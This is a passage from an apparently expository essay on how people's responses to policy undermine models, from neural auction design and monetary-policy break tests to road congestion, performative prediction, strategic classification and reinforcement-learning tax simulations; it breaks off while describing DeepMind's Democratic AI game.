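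*Automated mechanism design*, introduced by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm in 2002, uses a computer to design the rules. Early versions used linear programming to maximise expected payments, with a constraint for every lie a bidder might tell. Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026), in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, explain why this soon becomes impossible. If each bidder can place any of 10 values on each item, three bidders and two items give a million combinations of values, and with ten items there are 10³⁰.

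Researchers have trained neural networks to turn bids into allocations and payments. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, these networks rediscover known solutions such as Myerson's minimum price and beat standard rules in cases that theorists haven't solved.

Many auctions designed by neural networks are only approximately truthful. RegretNet, an early and influential network, is trained with a penalty on *regret*, the most a bidder could gain by lying. Measuring regret requires a search for the best lie, and a weak search makes an auction look more truthful than it is. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested several networks with stronger searches. One network's measured regret rose from 0.005 to 0.144, a factor of 28, when the search used another network's settings. For a different network, with five bidders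 and ten items, a three-hour search found regret of 0.00015, and a 217-hour search found 0.0052. A bidder with enough money at stake would run the longer search. Measured regret is therefore a proxy for true regret, and Goodhart's law applies to it.

Hidden regret also inflates reported revenue. Jiang and colleagues calculated a ceiling on the revenue of any strategy-proof auction. In one case where the true maximum is 12.74, RegretNet appeared to earn 12.81, but only because the figure assumes that bidders stay honest when they would gain by lying. GemNet, a newer system that produces exactly strategy-proof auctions, earned 12.74. In two cases without a known solution, the ceiling was within 1.8 and 3.7 percent of GemNet's revenue. So in small auctions, a learned rule can be strategy-proof and earn close to the most revenue possible.

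A neural network's rule is also hard to inspect. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the internal signals of a trained auction network into 512 features, of which at most 32 are active for any bidder and item. It then strengthens or weakens one feature at a time and measures the effect on revenue, payments and bidders' gain from lying. This could show an auditor how the network arrives at a price, but it can't prove that bidders can never gain by lying, because the method also relies on searching for profitable lies.

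These networks are trained for a given distribution of bidders' values. A company that runs auctions would have to estimate that distribution from past bids. A bidder who comes back every day could then bid low now so that the next version of the auction charges her less. She may therefore have a reason to lie over a year of auctions, even if each day's auction is strategy-proof.

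## How strongly people respond: the evidence from policy

The economists' objections explain why people would change their behaviour, but the harm to a planner depends on how much they change it. A bidder who could save money by misleading the auctioneer for a year may not bother if the saving is only a few cents. In the scalar example, the rule u = −1.6y still helps if people's response changes the 0.8 to any value between 0.4 and 1.8. If real responses stay within a margin like that, the engineer's model is good enough.

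Economists have tested this mostly on one event. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, changed how it set interest rates and came to react much more strongly to inflation. If Lucas was right, equations fitted to data from before the change should have stopped working afterward.

### Did Americans' habits change with the Fed?

Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, compared two kinds of model on data from 1966 to 1997. In the *backward-looking* model, inflation and output depend on past values, as in the models Lucas criticised. In the *forward-looking* models, which economists built in response to his critique, inflation and output depend on what people expect to happen.

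They fitted each model twice, first requiring the equations for inflation and output to keep the same parameters before and after the break, then letting the parameters differ. The second fit is always at least as good, so they tested whether it was better by more than chance would explain. If the parameters had not changed, an improvement at least as large as the one they found would arise by chance 35 percent of the time for the backward-looking model, 0.15 percent of the time for the better of the two forward-looking models, and practically never for the other. The forward-looking models, which were designed to survive a change of policy, therefore proved less stable than the backward-looking kind that Lucas had warned against.

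The result is weaker than it looks. Correcting for the small sample raises the 0.15 percent to 11 percent. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the most likely break date instead of assuming 1979, the backward-looking model also showed a break, in 1983, with a figure of about 2 percent. They also warned that a model that was stable under past policy changes might not be stable under larger ones.

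Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, asked why backward-looking equations looked so stable when the Fed had clearly changed its behaviour. He simulated economies in which people looked ahead and knew the central bank's rule, so Lucas was right by construction. Each ran for 120 quarters under an estimate of the Fed's early rule and 120 under an estimate of its later one. He then fitted a backward-looking model to the results and applied the *Chow test*, which compares the errors of one equation fitted to the whole period with those of separate equations fitted to each half.

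Rudebusch repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of model and rules. The test should report a break about 5 percent of the time when there is none. These economies always had a break, but the test typically reported one 6 percent of the time, and never more than 16 percent.

In Rudebusch's account, the Fed's policy changed substantially but had little effect on people's habits, largely because interest rates had little effect on spending. By one estimate he used, the Fed had raised its interest rate by 0.81 points for each point of inflation before 1980, and by 1.53 points after 1987. In a simple version of his model, the share of an output gap that carries over to the next period falls from 0.92 to 0.88 when the Fed switches from a weak rule to a strong one. If people look ahead much more than the evidence suggests, the share falls from 0.65 to 0.37. Even then, a feedback rule like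 the one in the scalar example, designed to cancel a share of 0.65, would leave the variance less than a tenth above its minimum. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the effect of interest rates on spending, the test detected the break up to 45 percent of the time.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, argued that the Chow test was the wrong instrument. It assumes that random errors are equally large in both periods, but a better policy also makes the economy calmer. In their simulations, the typical error in the inflation equation fell from 1.55 to 0.65 after the change. The test judges the calm period by the average noise of both periods, which has a variance of about 1.6, when the calm period's own variance is only 0.4. It therefore overlooks misses that should stand out. They corrected for this and compared how often each test detected a break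 that was really there:

| Simulated change of policy | Equation | Chow test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to inflation rises from 0.4 to 1.5 | Inflation | 9% | 45% |
| | Output | 3% | 17% |
| Response to inflation rises from 1.5 to 2.5 | Inflation | 10% | 23% |
| | Output | 6% | 16% |

The first change is special because it crosses a threshold. With a response of 0.4, borrowing gets cheaper in real terms as inflation rises, so a belief in higher inflation can bring it about, which can't happen with a response of 1.5. Rudebusch's method didn't work below the threshold, so he raised the early response in his simulations to 1.1. The disagreement is therefore partly about how bad policy was in the 1970s.

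When Lubik and Surico applied the corrected test to American data from 1960 to 2005, it detected breaks in inflation in 1981 and in output in 1983, where the Chow test had detected none. The dates fit the change at the Fed, though other changes in those years could have contributed. This is good evidence that habits did shift, and a reason not to read much into the earlier failures to find a shift. Even the corrected test misses the break in the output equation five times out of six. But a break this hard to detect may do little harm to a planner who corrects every quarter, as Rudebusch's small shifts suggest.

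### Measuring the response directly

A planner may be able to avoid the problem by measuring how people react to expected policy. McKay and Wolf (2023) proved in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* that, under certain conditions, these measurements are enough to predict the effects of a new rule without a model of why people behave as they do.

The method uses *policy shocks*, which are departures from the central bank's usual rule. Some take effect at once, and others are announcements about the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that oil becomes more expensive and the bank raises its rate by one point this year and next. An economist has measured three things:

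| Event | Inflation this year | Inflation next year |
|---|---|---|
| Oil price rise, with the bank's usual reaction | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Surprise rate rise of one point, this year only | −0.5 | 0 |
| Rate rise of one point next year, announced now | −0.4 | −0.5 |

To estimate what inflation would have been if the bank's rule had been to leave the rate alone, the economist removes the effects of both rate rises and gets 2.9 this year and 1.5 next year. An older method, which Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995, uses only surprises, one to cancel each year's rise, and gives 2.5 and 1.5. The difference of 0.4 in this year's figures is the effect of people knowing that the rate will not rise next year, an effect Lucas accused economists of leaving out.

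McKay and Wolf's method requires two main assumptions. The first is that people respond only to the path of interest rates they expect, whatever the reason for it. This fails if people treat a rate rise as a sign that the central bank knows something they don't. The second is that effects are proportional, so a two-point rise has twice the effect of a one-point rise. The method therefore suits comparisons between rules for smoothing the economy's ups and downs, but not a change in the inflation target itself.

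The method also needs a separate measured shock for every future period in which the new rule would matter, and economists have only a few. McKay and Wolf suggest combining the available shocks to imitate the new rule as closely as possible. Using two well-known series of monetary shocks, one short-lived and one more gradual, they could imitate several rules quite accurately after a setback to investment, but not a rule that holds the interest rate fixed.

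Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, accept the proof but doubt that anyone can obtain the measurements. When a rate rises, economists can't tell from data on rates and inflation how much of the rise was a surprise and how much people had known about since last quarter. There are more kinds of shock than data series, so economists can't separate the shocks without knowing a good deal about the economy's structure, and the method was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

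Fujiwara and Pagan also tested the approximation on a small model whose true answer they knew. An exact prediction required six shocks. Under the new rule, inflation should have risen by 0.49 in the first period and 0.23 in the second, but with only two shocks the method predicted a rise of 0.24 and then a fall of 0.22. McKay and Wolf had said that the quality of the approximation depends on the application. An economist can check how closely the shocks imitate the new rule, but Fujiwara and Pagan point out that this doesn't show how wrong the predicted inflation is.

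Their objection is serious for a central bank, which has to rely on whatever surprises have happened in the past, but less so for a planner that can make and record its own announcements. A firm, for example, could tell some customers about next month's price and not others. The assumption of proportional effects would still limit how far the firm could go beyond the prices it had tried.

### Roads fill up

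Estimates of how people respond to new roads are much clearer. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, studied interstate highways in 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. They found that when an area's lane kilometres of interstate increase by 10 percent, the distance people drive on those highways rises by about 10 percent.

Duranton and Turner tested whether highways cause driving or are simply built where traffic is growing. Comparing different areas, and allowing for population and geography, they found that 10 percent more highway went with 8.6 percent more driving. When they compared changes within each area over ten years, which removes any lasting differences between areas, 10 percent more highway went with 10 percent more driving. They also predicted each area's highways from old maps, including a 1947 highway plan, the railway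 lines of 1898 and the routes of explorers from 1835 to 1850. Engineers drew the 1947 plan to connect the big cities of the time, so it shouldn't reflect later growth in traffic. From these comparisons, Duranton and Turner concluded that roads do cause traffic.

In the example of the widened road, 500 extra drivers came and commuters kept half of the time saving. If traffic had grown in proportion to the road, 1,000 extra drivers would have come and the trip would have taken 30 minutes again. A single road may behave differently from a whole area's highways. The estimates also describe changes over a decade, so trips may still be shorter for the first few years.

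The extra driving came from residents who drove more, from commercial traffic and from people who moved to the area. Surprisingly little was traffic diverted from other roads. Duranton and Turner also found no evidence that public transport reduces driving, which makes sense if each commuter who switches to the train leaves room for another driver.

Drivers' strategic response to new roads is therefore large but regular. The estimates stay close to one-for-one across two decades and many cities, so an engineer can put the number into the model and get a usable forecast. A large response does the most damage when it also changes with the rule, as in Lucas's tax credit example.

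### Insulated homes that saved too little

The same explanation seems plausible when home insulation saves less energy than engineers forecast. Insulation makes heating cheaper, so people may spend some of the savings on keeping their homes warmer. Economists call this the *rebound effect*.

In *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018) tested a federal programme that insulates the homes of low-income families and replaces their furnaces. The programme pays only for work that is worth the cost according to an engineering model. They randomly picked a quarter of about 30,000 eligible households in Michigan and encouraged them to apply, with home visits, phone calls and help with the forms. Participation rose from less than 1 percent to about 6 percent.

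Because the encouragement was assigned at random, a difference in energy use between the two groups must come from the extra participants. For example, if the encouraged group used 1 percent less energy on average and 5 percent of its homes joined because of the encouragement, those homes would have saved an average of about 20 percent.

Each home saved an estimated 10 to 20 percent of its energy, about 30 percent of what the engineering model had projected. The work cost about $5,150 per home, roughly twice the value of the energy it saved.

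Fowlie and colleagues measured indoor temperatures and thermostat settings to see whether rebound explained the gap. They found no evidence that insulated homes were significantly warmer. Families could still have been more comfortable, since a less draughty room feels warmer at the same temperature, but that would tend to make them turn the thermostat down and save energy. To explain the whole gap, rebound would have to offset 70 percent of the projected savings, and an increase in heating that large should have been easy to notice. It is more likely that the engineering model was wrong about the houses.

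Earlier researchers often couldn't tell whether a forecast had failed because the engineers were wrong or because people had changed their behavior. Fowlie and colleagues describe a 1986 study that assumed the engineers' estimates were correct and used them to calculate how much more heating people wanted. With that method, an engineer's mistake about a wall is counted as a resident's decision about heating. Economists make the same error when they blame every failed forecast on people's responses.

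The programme also lacked feedback, which a control engineer would have sought first from gas meter readings. According to a survey that Fowlie and colleagues cite, regulators in 81 percent of American states with substantial efficiency programmes measured savings with the engineers' advance estimates. Chicago Policy Review's *Beyond the Rebound Effect* (2020) relays the view that engineering firms never built actual results into their models because they developed them in a culture with no penalty for missing the promised savings.

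### Seat belts and road charges

Car safety rules are the best-known case in which an economist argued that people had undone a regulation. Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that American safety standards had not reduced road deaths, because drivers who felt safer took more risks, partly at the expense of pedestrians. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested this by comparing American states as they adopted seat-belt laws. If belts made drivers reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died where the laws increased belt use, but Cohen and Einav found no significant increase. Belts saved lives overall, though fewer than the federal safety agency had estimated. Insulation also fell short of its official forecast, and in both cases the evidence didn't support the popular explanation for the shortfall.

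A congestion charge is different because the planner wants people to respond. Since January 2025 New York has charged most cars $9 to enter Manhattan below 60th Street during the day, and the transit authority counted roughly a tenth fewer vehicles entering in the first year. An engineer who assumed that traffic was fixed would have seen revenue as the only reason for the charge. The charge also avoids the problem with wider roads, since drivers tempted by the emptier streets still have to pay.

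### When to expect a large response

These cases are too few and too different for a formula, but they suggest what a planner should look at first.

People respond more to a policy when it affects them more. This is clearest in Rudebusch's simulations, where people's habits hardly depended on the central bank's rule as long as interest rates had little effect on them. The stakes also differ between a wider road, which saves a driver time every day, and a seat belt, which reduces a risk that most drivers rarely think about. Even when the stakes are high, people may not respond if it takes effort. In Michigan, about 94 percent of the households encouraged to join a programme offering thousands of dollars' worth of free work didn't take part. They would have had to fill in forms and let builders into their homes, whereas using a new road takes no preparation. A planner should therefore expect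 a stronger response from people who can respond with little effort, and a stronger one still from firms that can pay someone to do it for them.

Responses usually grow over time. Drivers can change their route within a week, but moving house or relocating a warehouse takes years, and both the quick and the slow changes contribute to the traffic that Duranton and Turner measured. A trial of a few months would have missed most of the response. But a temporary policy can produce a larger response than a permanent one, as Lucas's tax credit did, so a short trial can also overstate the response to a permanent rule.

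Finally, large policy changes are riskier than small ones, especially if they cross a threshold. In Lubik and Surico's simulations, the corrected test detected the break in inflation about twice as often when the central bank moved from a policy that let inflation feed on itself to one that didn't. A planner who has made only small changes may have years of data in which people hardly reacted, and still know little about how they would react to a large one.

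## Whether a model can keep up by retraining

An engineer could reply that the planner should make the large change anyway, measure how people react and fit the model again. Machine-learning engineers call this *retraining*. The feedback rule u = −1.6y corrects only the planner's action, while retraining also corrects the model. But by the Lucas critique, acting on the new model can make it out of date, so the planner may have to keep retraining.

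Kydland and Prescott simulated this loop in 1977 for an investment tax credit. Econometricians first estimate how firms invest while the government leaves the credit alone. The planner then uses optimal control to find the best rule for varying the credit, assuming that firms will keep investing as before. Firms adapt to the rule. The econometricians conclude that there has been "structural change" and estimate again, and the planner computes another rule. Kydland and Prescott thought this was essentially what governments were doing.

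The loop usually settled on a rule that the planner had no reason to change, given how firms now behaved, although simple alternatives did better. In one example, the first two rounds made the economy steadier, so a planner who evaluated the method then would have judged it a success. Performance got worse after the third round, and the loop ended at a policy clearly worse than keeping the credit fixed. In another example, the loop never settled, and the economy's swings grew with every round. Kydland and Prescott summarised these results in a page and didn't report how many cases they tried, so we can't tell how often such failures occur.

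### A stable model may not be the best one

Machine-learning researchers now study the same loop under the name *performative prediction*, in which using the model changes the data that the planner wants to predict. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the theory in 2020.

Suppose a city runs a bicycle hire scheme. With invented numbers, demand averages 10 + 0.25 × capacity, because a bigger scheme attracts more riders, and the city's payoff is

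capacity × demand − capacity²/2

A planner who takes demand as fixed gets the highest payoff by setting capacity equal to demand. The city starts with the 10 people who would ride anyway, then retrains after each round:

| | Capacity | Demand that follows | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 10 | 12.5 | 75.0 |
| Second round | 12.5 | 13.1 | 85.9 |
| Third round | 13.1 | 13.3 | 88.2 |
| Where retraining settles | 13.3 | 13.3 | 88.9 |
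| Best possible | 20 | 15 | 100 |

If the city tried a capacity of 20, only 15 riders would come. A planner who retrained on that figure would decide the scheme was too big and cut capacity to 15, then to 13.75, and so on back to 13.3.

The *distribution map* gives the data that each possible model would produce, which here is the formula for demand. A model is *stable* if it is the best choice for the data it produces, as 13.3 is. It is *optimal* if no other model would do better once people have responded, as is the case for 20. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that a planner can check stability using only data from the current model. Checking optimality requires knowing what data every other model would produce. Retraining never supplies this knowledge, so Kydland and Prescott's planner could settle on an inferior rule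 and see nothing wrong.

A stable model can even do harm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of hospital models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment when the estimate is high, some patients will die because of the prediction, and data on their deaths will seem to confirm it.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if people respond weakly enough. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, restate the condition as

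ε × β / γ < 1

The *sensitivity* ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. β limits how fast the slope of the planner's loss can change. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a large γ means that the best choice is well defined and the loss rises quickly away from it. In the bicycle example β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.25, so each round's distance from 13.3 is a quarter of the previous round's.

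People's response can also move the outcome in the opposite direction to the prediction. For example, the more parking wardens a town sends out, the fewer drivers park illegally. Suppose offences average 10 − 1.5 × wardens, and the town retrains by setting the number of wardens equal to the latest count of offences. Four wardens would be stable, because they would result in four offences. But if the town starts with 5, retraining gives 2.5, then 6.25, 0.6 and 9.1, each one and a half times as far from 4 as the last and on the opposite side. With 9.1 wardens nobody parks illegally, so the town withdraws them all, counts 10 offences and sends out 10 wardens. It then alternates between none and 10 indefinitely.

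### People who game the model

In 2016 Moritz Hardt and colleagues had studied a narrower problem, *strategic classification*, in which people alter their data to get a better decision. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) describes it as a game in which the planner first announces a rule. People then decide how far to alter their data, weighing the benefit against the effort or expense, and the planner applies the rule to what they report.

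Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose natural credit score is at least 60. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant and each extra point takes effort worth 0.1, so nobody will add more than 10 points. If the lender sets the threshold at 60, people with natural scores of 50 or more get loans. If the threshold is 70, only people with natural scores of at least 60 get them, although those between 60 and 70 have to put effort into looking better than they are. A lender who knows how much effort a point takes can set the threshold at 70 from the start, while one who retrains might reach it after several rounds of bad loans.

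Hardt and colleagues showed how to compute a nearly optimal rule efficiently for certain simple cost functions, but no fast method is known for the general case. They also assumed that everyone has the same cost function. If half the applicants can't raise their scores at all, no threshold classifies everyone correctly, because a threshold of 70 turns away honest people who score 65 and a threshold of 60 admits people who have faked their way up from 55.

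Some responses are also welcome. Podimata contrasts a student who changes schools to get a better class ranking with one who studies harder. A rule that discouraged every response would discourage the studying too.

### An experiment on phones in Nairobi

In Kenya, lenders score applicants for small loans by how they use their phones, so borrowers have a reason to find out which habits raise the score. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that imitates these lenders. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use from the 1,557 people in Nairobi who installed it.

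In some weeks participants received a flat payment, which let the researchers see their normal habits. In other weeks the app offered a randomly chosen reward for one habit, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Björkegren and colleagues used the responses to estimate how hard each habit is to fake. They estimated that the same reward per action produces about 14 times as many extra texts as extra outgoing calls.

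In the last weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use looked like that of a high earner, an intelligent person or some other type. Björkegren and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of two kinds of formula. A standard formula used the habits that best predicted the trait in normal weeks. A robust formula also accounted for estimated gaming, mostly by giving less weight to habits that are easy to fake. Some participants saw the formula, with a calculator to work out their earnings, and others saw only the reward.

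The table gives the typical error in the weekly payment, averaged over all the traits:

| | Standard formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Participants don't see the formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants see the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Researchers' forecast for the second row | $7.78 | $4.02 |

Publishing the standard formula raised the error by 23 percent (standard error 5.9 percentage points) compared with keeping it secret, while publishing the robust formula raised it by 9.3 percent (standard error 4.2 points) from the same baseline. Because people were assigned formulas at random, this is good evidence that a planner can measure people's response in advance and allow for it.

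The last row gives a reason for caution about the method, though. The researchers' model of gaming forecast that the standard formula would do far worse than it did, so people gamed it much less than expected. They had only a week to try and a few dollars to gain, whereas a professional fraudster would try for longer. Phone habits also explained just 3 percent of the variation in income, which left both formulas with little accuracy to lose. Keeping the formula secret worked well too. Among participants who didn't see it, 61 percent of the estimated changes in habits went in the wrong direction, while among those who did, 75 percent went in the right one.

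Experiments like this are expensive, so the researchers also asked people hypothetical questions about how much they would change their habits. A calculation from figures in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) suggests that a formula for income based on the answers would achieve about four-fifths of the improvement that the experimental estimates allow, while a formula for intelligence would achieve none.

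### Retraining against gaming, in simulation

The researchers didn't try retraining in Nairobi. They compared it with the robust method in a simulation they designed to show how badly retraining can fail. In the simulation, one habit predicts the outcome well but is easy to fake, and half the people are ten times better at faking than the rest.

| Formula | Loss on the data used to fit it | Loss once people respond |
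|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Retrained three times | 1.89 | 1,488 |
| Robust | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The first retraining removes the reward for the faked habit, so people stop faking it. The habit is then informative again in the next round's data, so the planner restores the reward and people resume faking. The formula is still alternating between rewarding the habit and ignoring it after a thousand rounds. Each version fits the latest data well, so a planner who judged the system by that fit would never see the problem.

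This planner uses only the latest data. In an earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), the planner in a similar simulation keeps the data from every round. The loss starts at 3,961, and the first three retrainings bring it down to 626, then 8.4, then 4.4. After a hundred it is 2.1, compared with 1.9 for the robust formula. Getting close to equilibrium takes more than a thousand formulas, as the researchers stress, but the third formula had already removed nearly all of the loss. Whether a planner can tolerate the very large losses from the first two depends on what the formula controls.

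### What the newest proofs add

Some problems have no stable model for retraining to find. Farina and Perdomo give the example of schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. In an extreme version, every pupil with a predicted chance of one half or less gets help and graduates, and no other pupil gets help or graduates. If the prediction is 0, the pupil gets help and graduates, so retraining raises it to 1. The pupil then gets no help and fails, so retraining lowers it to 0 again.

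Farina and Perdomo prove that a planner can always get stability by switching at random between models. The models must come from a *no-regret* algorithm, one whose average loss ends up almost as low as that of the best single model on the same data. Many ordinary methods qualify, and retraining on all past data is one of them for common loss functions. This fits the earlier simulation, where keeping the old data stopped the swings. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond, whereas earlier proofs required the response to be weak and smooth.

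The theorem's guarantee covers only comparisons "on the same data". No other capacity would have done better on the data that a bicycle scheme with a capacity of 13.3 produces, but a capacity of 20 would have produced different data. The theorem therefore addresses Kydland and Prescott's report that the loop may never settle, but not their complaint about where it settles. In the school example, the planner can reach stability by choosing at random between a prediction of exactly one half and one slightly higher. Half the pupils then get no help and fail. A fixed prediction of one half would be just as accurate and every pupil would graduate, but that prediction isn't stable.

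In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) asks what retraining ends up rewarding when the model's influence is strong. In one example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. Suppose watch time is the video's quality plus 3 times the prediction. The platform starts with a prediction of 8 for a dull video of quality 1, and a prediction of 1 for a better video of quality 2. With plain retraining, both predictions grow forever and the dull video stays ahead.

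Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions. A penalty of 6 divides each new prediction by 7. The better video overtakes the dull one in the fourth round, and the predictions settle at 0.5 and 0.25, in proportion to quality. They are only a seventh of the actual watch times, but the ranking is right. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty has this effect however strong the feedback is, provided that part of the outcome, which he calls the *stable signal*, doesn't depend on the model.

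The ranking is reliable only if predictions influence every video equally. If the influence is 5 for the dull video and 1 for the better one, retraining with the same penalty settles at 0.5 for the dull video and 0.33 for the better one. Hardt allows for such differences and notes that the result may no longer be proportional to quality. Retraining then also favours videos that respond most strongly to promotion, and people who are good at gaming the system would presumably try to make theirs respond that way.

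### Learning the response from the loop itself

Hardt also proves that, in the simple linear case, two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the strength of the feedback. In the bicycle example, capacity rises by 2.5 and then by 0.625. Dividing the second rise by the first gives 0.25, the figure in the formula for demand. The city can subtract that effect to find the 10 riders who would come whatever the capacity. It can then calculate the best capacity, 20, instead of settling for 13.3.

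This works only if nothing else is changing. Suppose demand would have grown by 1 each round whatever the city did. Capacity then goes from 10 to 13.5 to 15.4, and the same calculation gives a response of 0.54. Under the city's payoff formula, a bigger scheme is always better if the response is above 0.5, so the city would conclude it should expand without limit. The Nairobi experiment avoided this mistake by offering different rewards to different people in the same week.

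A planner can also try a model on some people before using it on everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how wrong the results of such a trial can be. The limits allow for the worst case, in which people in the trial behave as the model predicts and everyone else does the opposite, so the actual error may be much smaller. The limits loosen as the planner changes people's lives more, so it can be less certain of what it has learned about them. The paper shows this with German employment records, where the limits loosen as predictions send more job seekers to training courses.

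### When people adapt faster than the planner

In the basic theory, people finish responding to each model before the planner retrains. The planner's job would be easier if people responded more slowly. If drivers in the parking example make only half of their adjustment before the town counts offences again, a town that starts with 5 wardens moves to 3.75, then 4.06, and settles at 4. The drivers' eventual response is still −1.5 per warden, which produced endless swings when they adjusted fully between counts. The number of wardens settles as long as drivers complete less than 80 percent of their adjustment between counts.

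The town could therefore retrain more often. If drivers respond too quickly for that, it can instead change the number of wardens by only half as much as the latest count implies, which steadies the loop just as well. Central banks prefer this kind of gradual adjustment, and it has the same drawback here, since the town will also be slow to react when offences rise for some other reason.

Retraining more often helps only if the new data arrive in time. A lender still has to wait to see who repays, however quickly it can retrain its model. Björkegren and colleagues note that a social media platform may need years to learn that foreign actors have gamed the way it ranks posts.

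People also get better at responding. Suppose each warden at first prevents half an offence, and the town has settled at 6.7 wardens. If drivers become more cautious and each warden prevents 1.5 offences, offences fall to zero, the town withdraws its wardens and the swings begin. The town could not have predicted this from its earlier data, even after years of stability. Hardt shows that retraining can cope with a changing response if the penalty is large enough for the strongest response that ever occurs. The model may then never settle, but the effects of its early mistakes fade. But the planner would have to guess that strongest response in advance.

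Retraining helps least against someone who learns the model's rule without revealing that he is doing so. Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg story about a scam artist who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished. The lender could have retrained its model that night, but the money was already gone. A cap on each day's lending to new customers would have limited the loss without requiring the lender to predict anything about him.

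## Whether simulated people can predict real responses

A lender that let simulated borrowers attack its scoring rule might have found the trick with the 30 SIM cards before it lost any money. In this newer engineering answer to Lucas, the planner announces each candidate policy to simulated people and watches how they respond. They can form new habits under each policy, so the planner doesn't have to assume that old habits will last, but must still assume that simulated people respond as real people would.

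### A tax planner that learns alongside its taxpayers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, built mainly at the software company Salesforce. Four or ten simulated workers move around a small map, gathering wood and stone, trading, and building houses for coins. The most skilled worker earns up to three times as much per house as the least skilled. A simulated government sets tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years and shares out the revenue equally.

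Workers and government both use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that raise its score. The training has two levels:

1. Each worker learns how to gather, trade and build under the current taxes. Its score rises with its income after tax and falls with the work it does.
2. The planner observes the result and adjusts the tax rates to raise its own score, such as total income multiplied by a measure of equality. The workers then have to adapt to the new rates.

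This loop is unstable because workers who face high taxes before they have learned to earn anything may stop working, and the planner then learns from a population that doesn't work. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the cost of work first and taxes later, and kept tax rates largely random until the workers had experienced many different tax schedules. The planner failed to improve when it started optimising too soon.

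Zheng and colleagues compared the planner mainly with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which computes the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a simple economy that satisfies the formula's assumptions, the planner set nearly the same rates. In the world of wood and stone, the planner's score for equality times income was 12 percent higher than the formula's with four workers and 8.6 percent higher with ten. The comparison gave the formula an advantage, because they used whichever value for the strength of the response worked best.

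The formula did worse because it assumes that workers don't affect one another. When the tax on high incomes rises, the best builder buys less wood and stone, and the poorer workers who sell them earn less.

The workers also discovered that they could avoid tax by shifting income between years, which nobody had programmed them to do. Suppose the rate is 40 percent on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 20 percent above that. A worker who earns 100 in each of two years pays 80, but one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 60.

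Zheng and colleagues concluded that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique". That is true inside the simulation, where behaviour changes with policy. But the simulated workers can't hide income and have far fewer choices than people in a real economy. Zheng and colleagues say that their conclusions aren't meant for the real world.

*The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the study, includes trials in which online workers in the United States, 58 in one batch and 57 in another, played in groups of four for real money. The researchers took a tax schedule from the simulation and changed only the income levels at which each rate began. Measured by equality multiplied by income, this schedule did about as well as Saez's and significantly better than having no taxes. On a measure that gives more weight to the poorest players, it scored higher than every alternative.

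It is encouraging that a schedule from a simulation worked on people at all. But the researchers had turned off trading because they couldn't make it easy enough to use, and trading is how one worker's taxes affect another's income. The trial therefore couldn't show whether the planner's main advantage over the formula carries over to people. The researchers also dropped 14 of the 125 games because the group had earned too little, which is risky when income is part of the score. People also blocked rivals from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

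### Players who imitate people

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, trained their simulated players to copy human behaviour. In their game, four players receive coins each round and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a rule determines how to divide it. Say one player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three have 2 each and contribute everything. The fund then grows from 11 to 17.6, and the three standard rules divide it like this:

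| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares ("strict egalitarian") | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed ("libertarian") | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed ("liberal egalitarian") | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The last rule rewards poorer players for their effort, but the rich player puts in 5 and gets back 2.5. In the experiments, rich players contributed less under this rule when the others were poorer.

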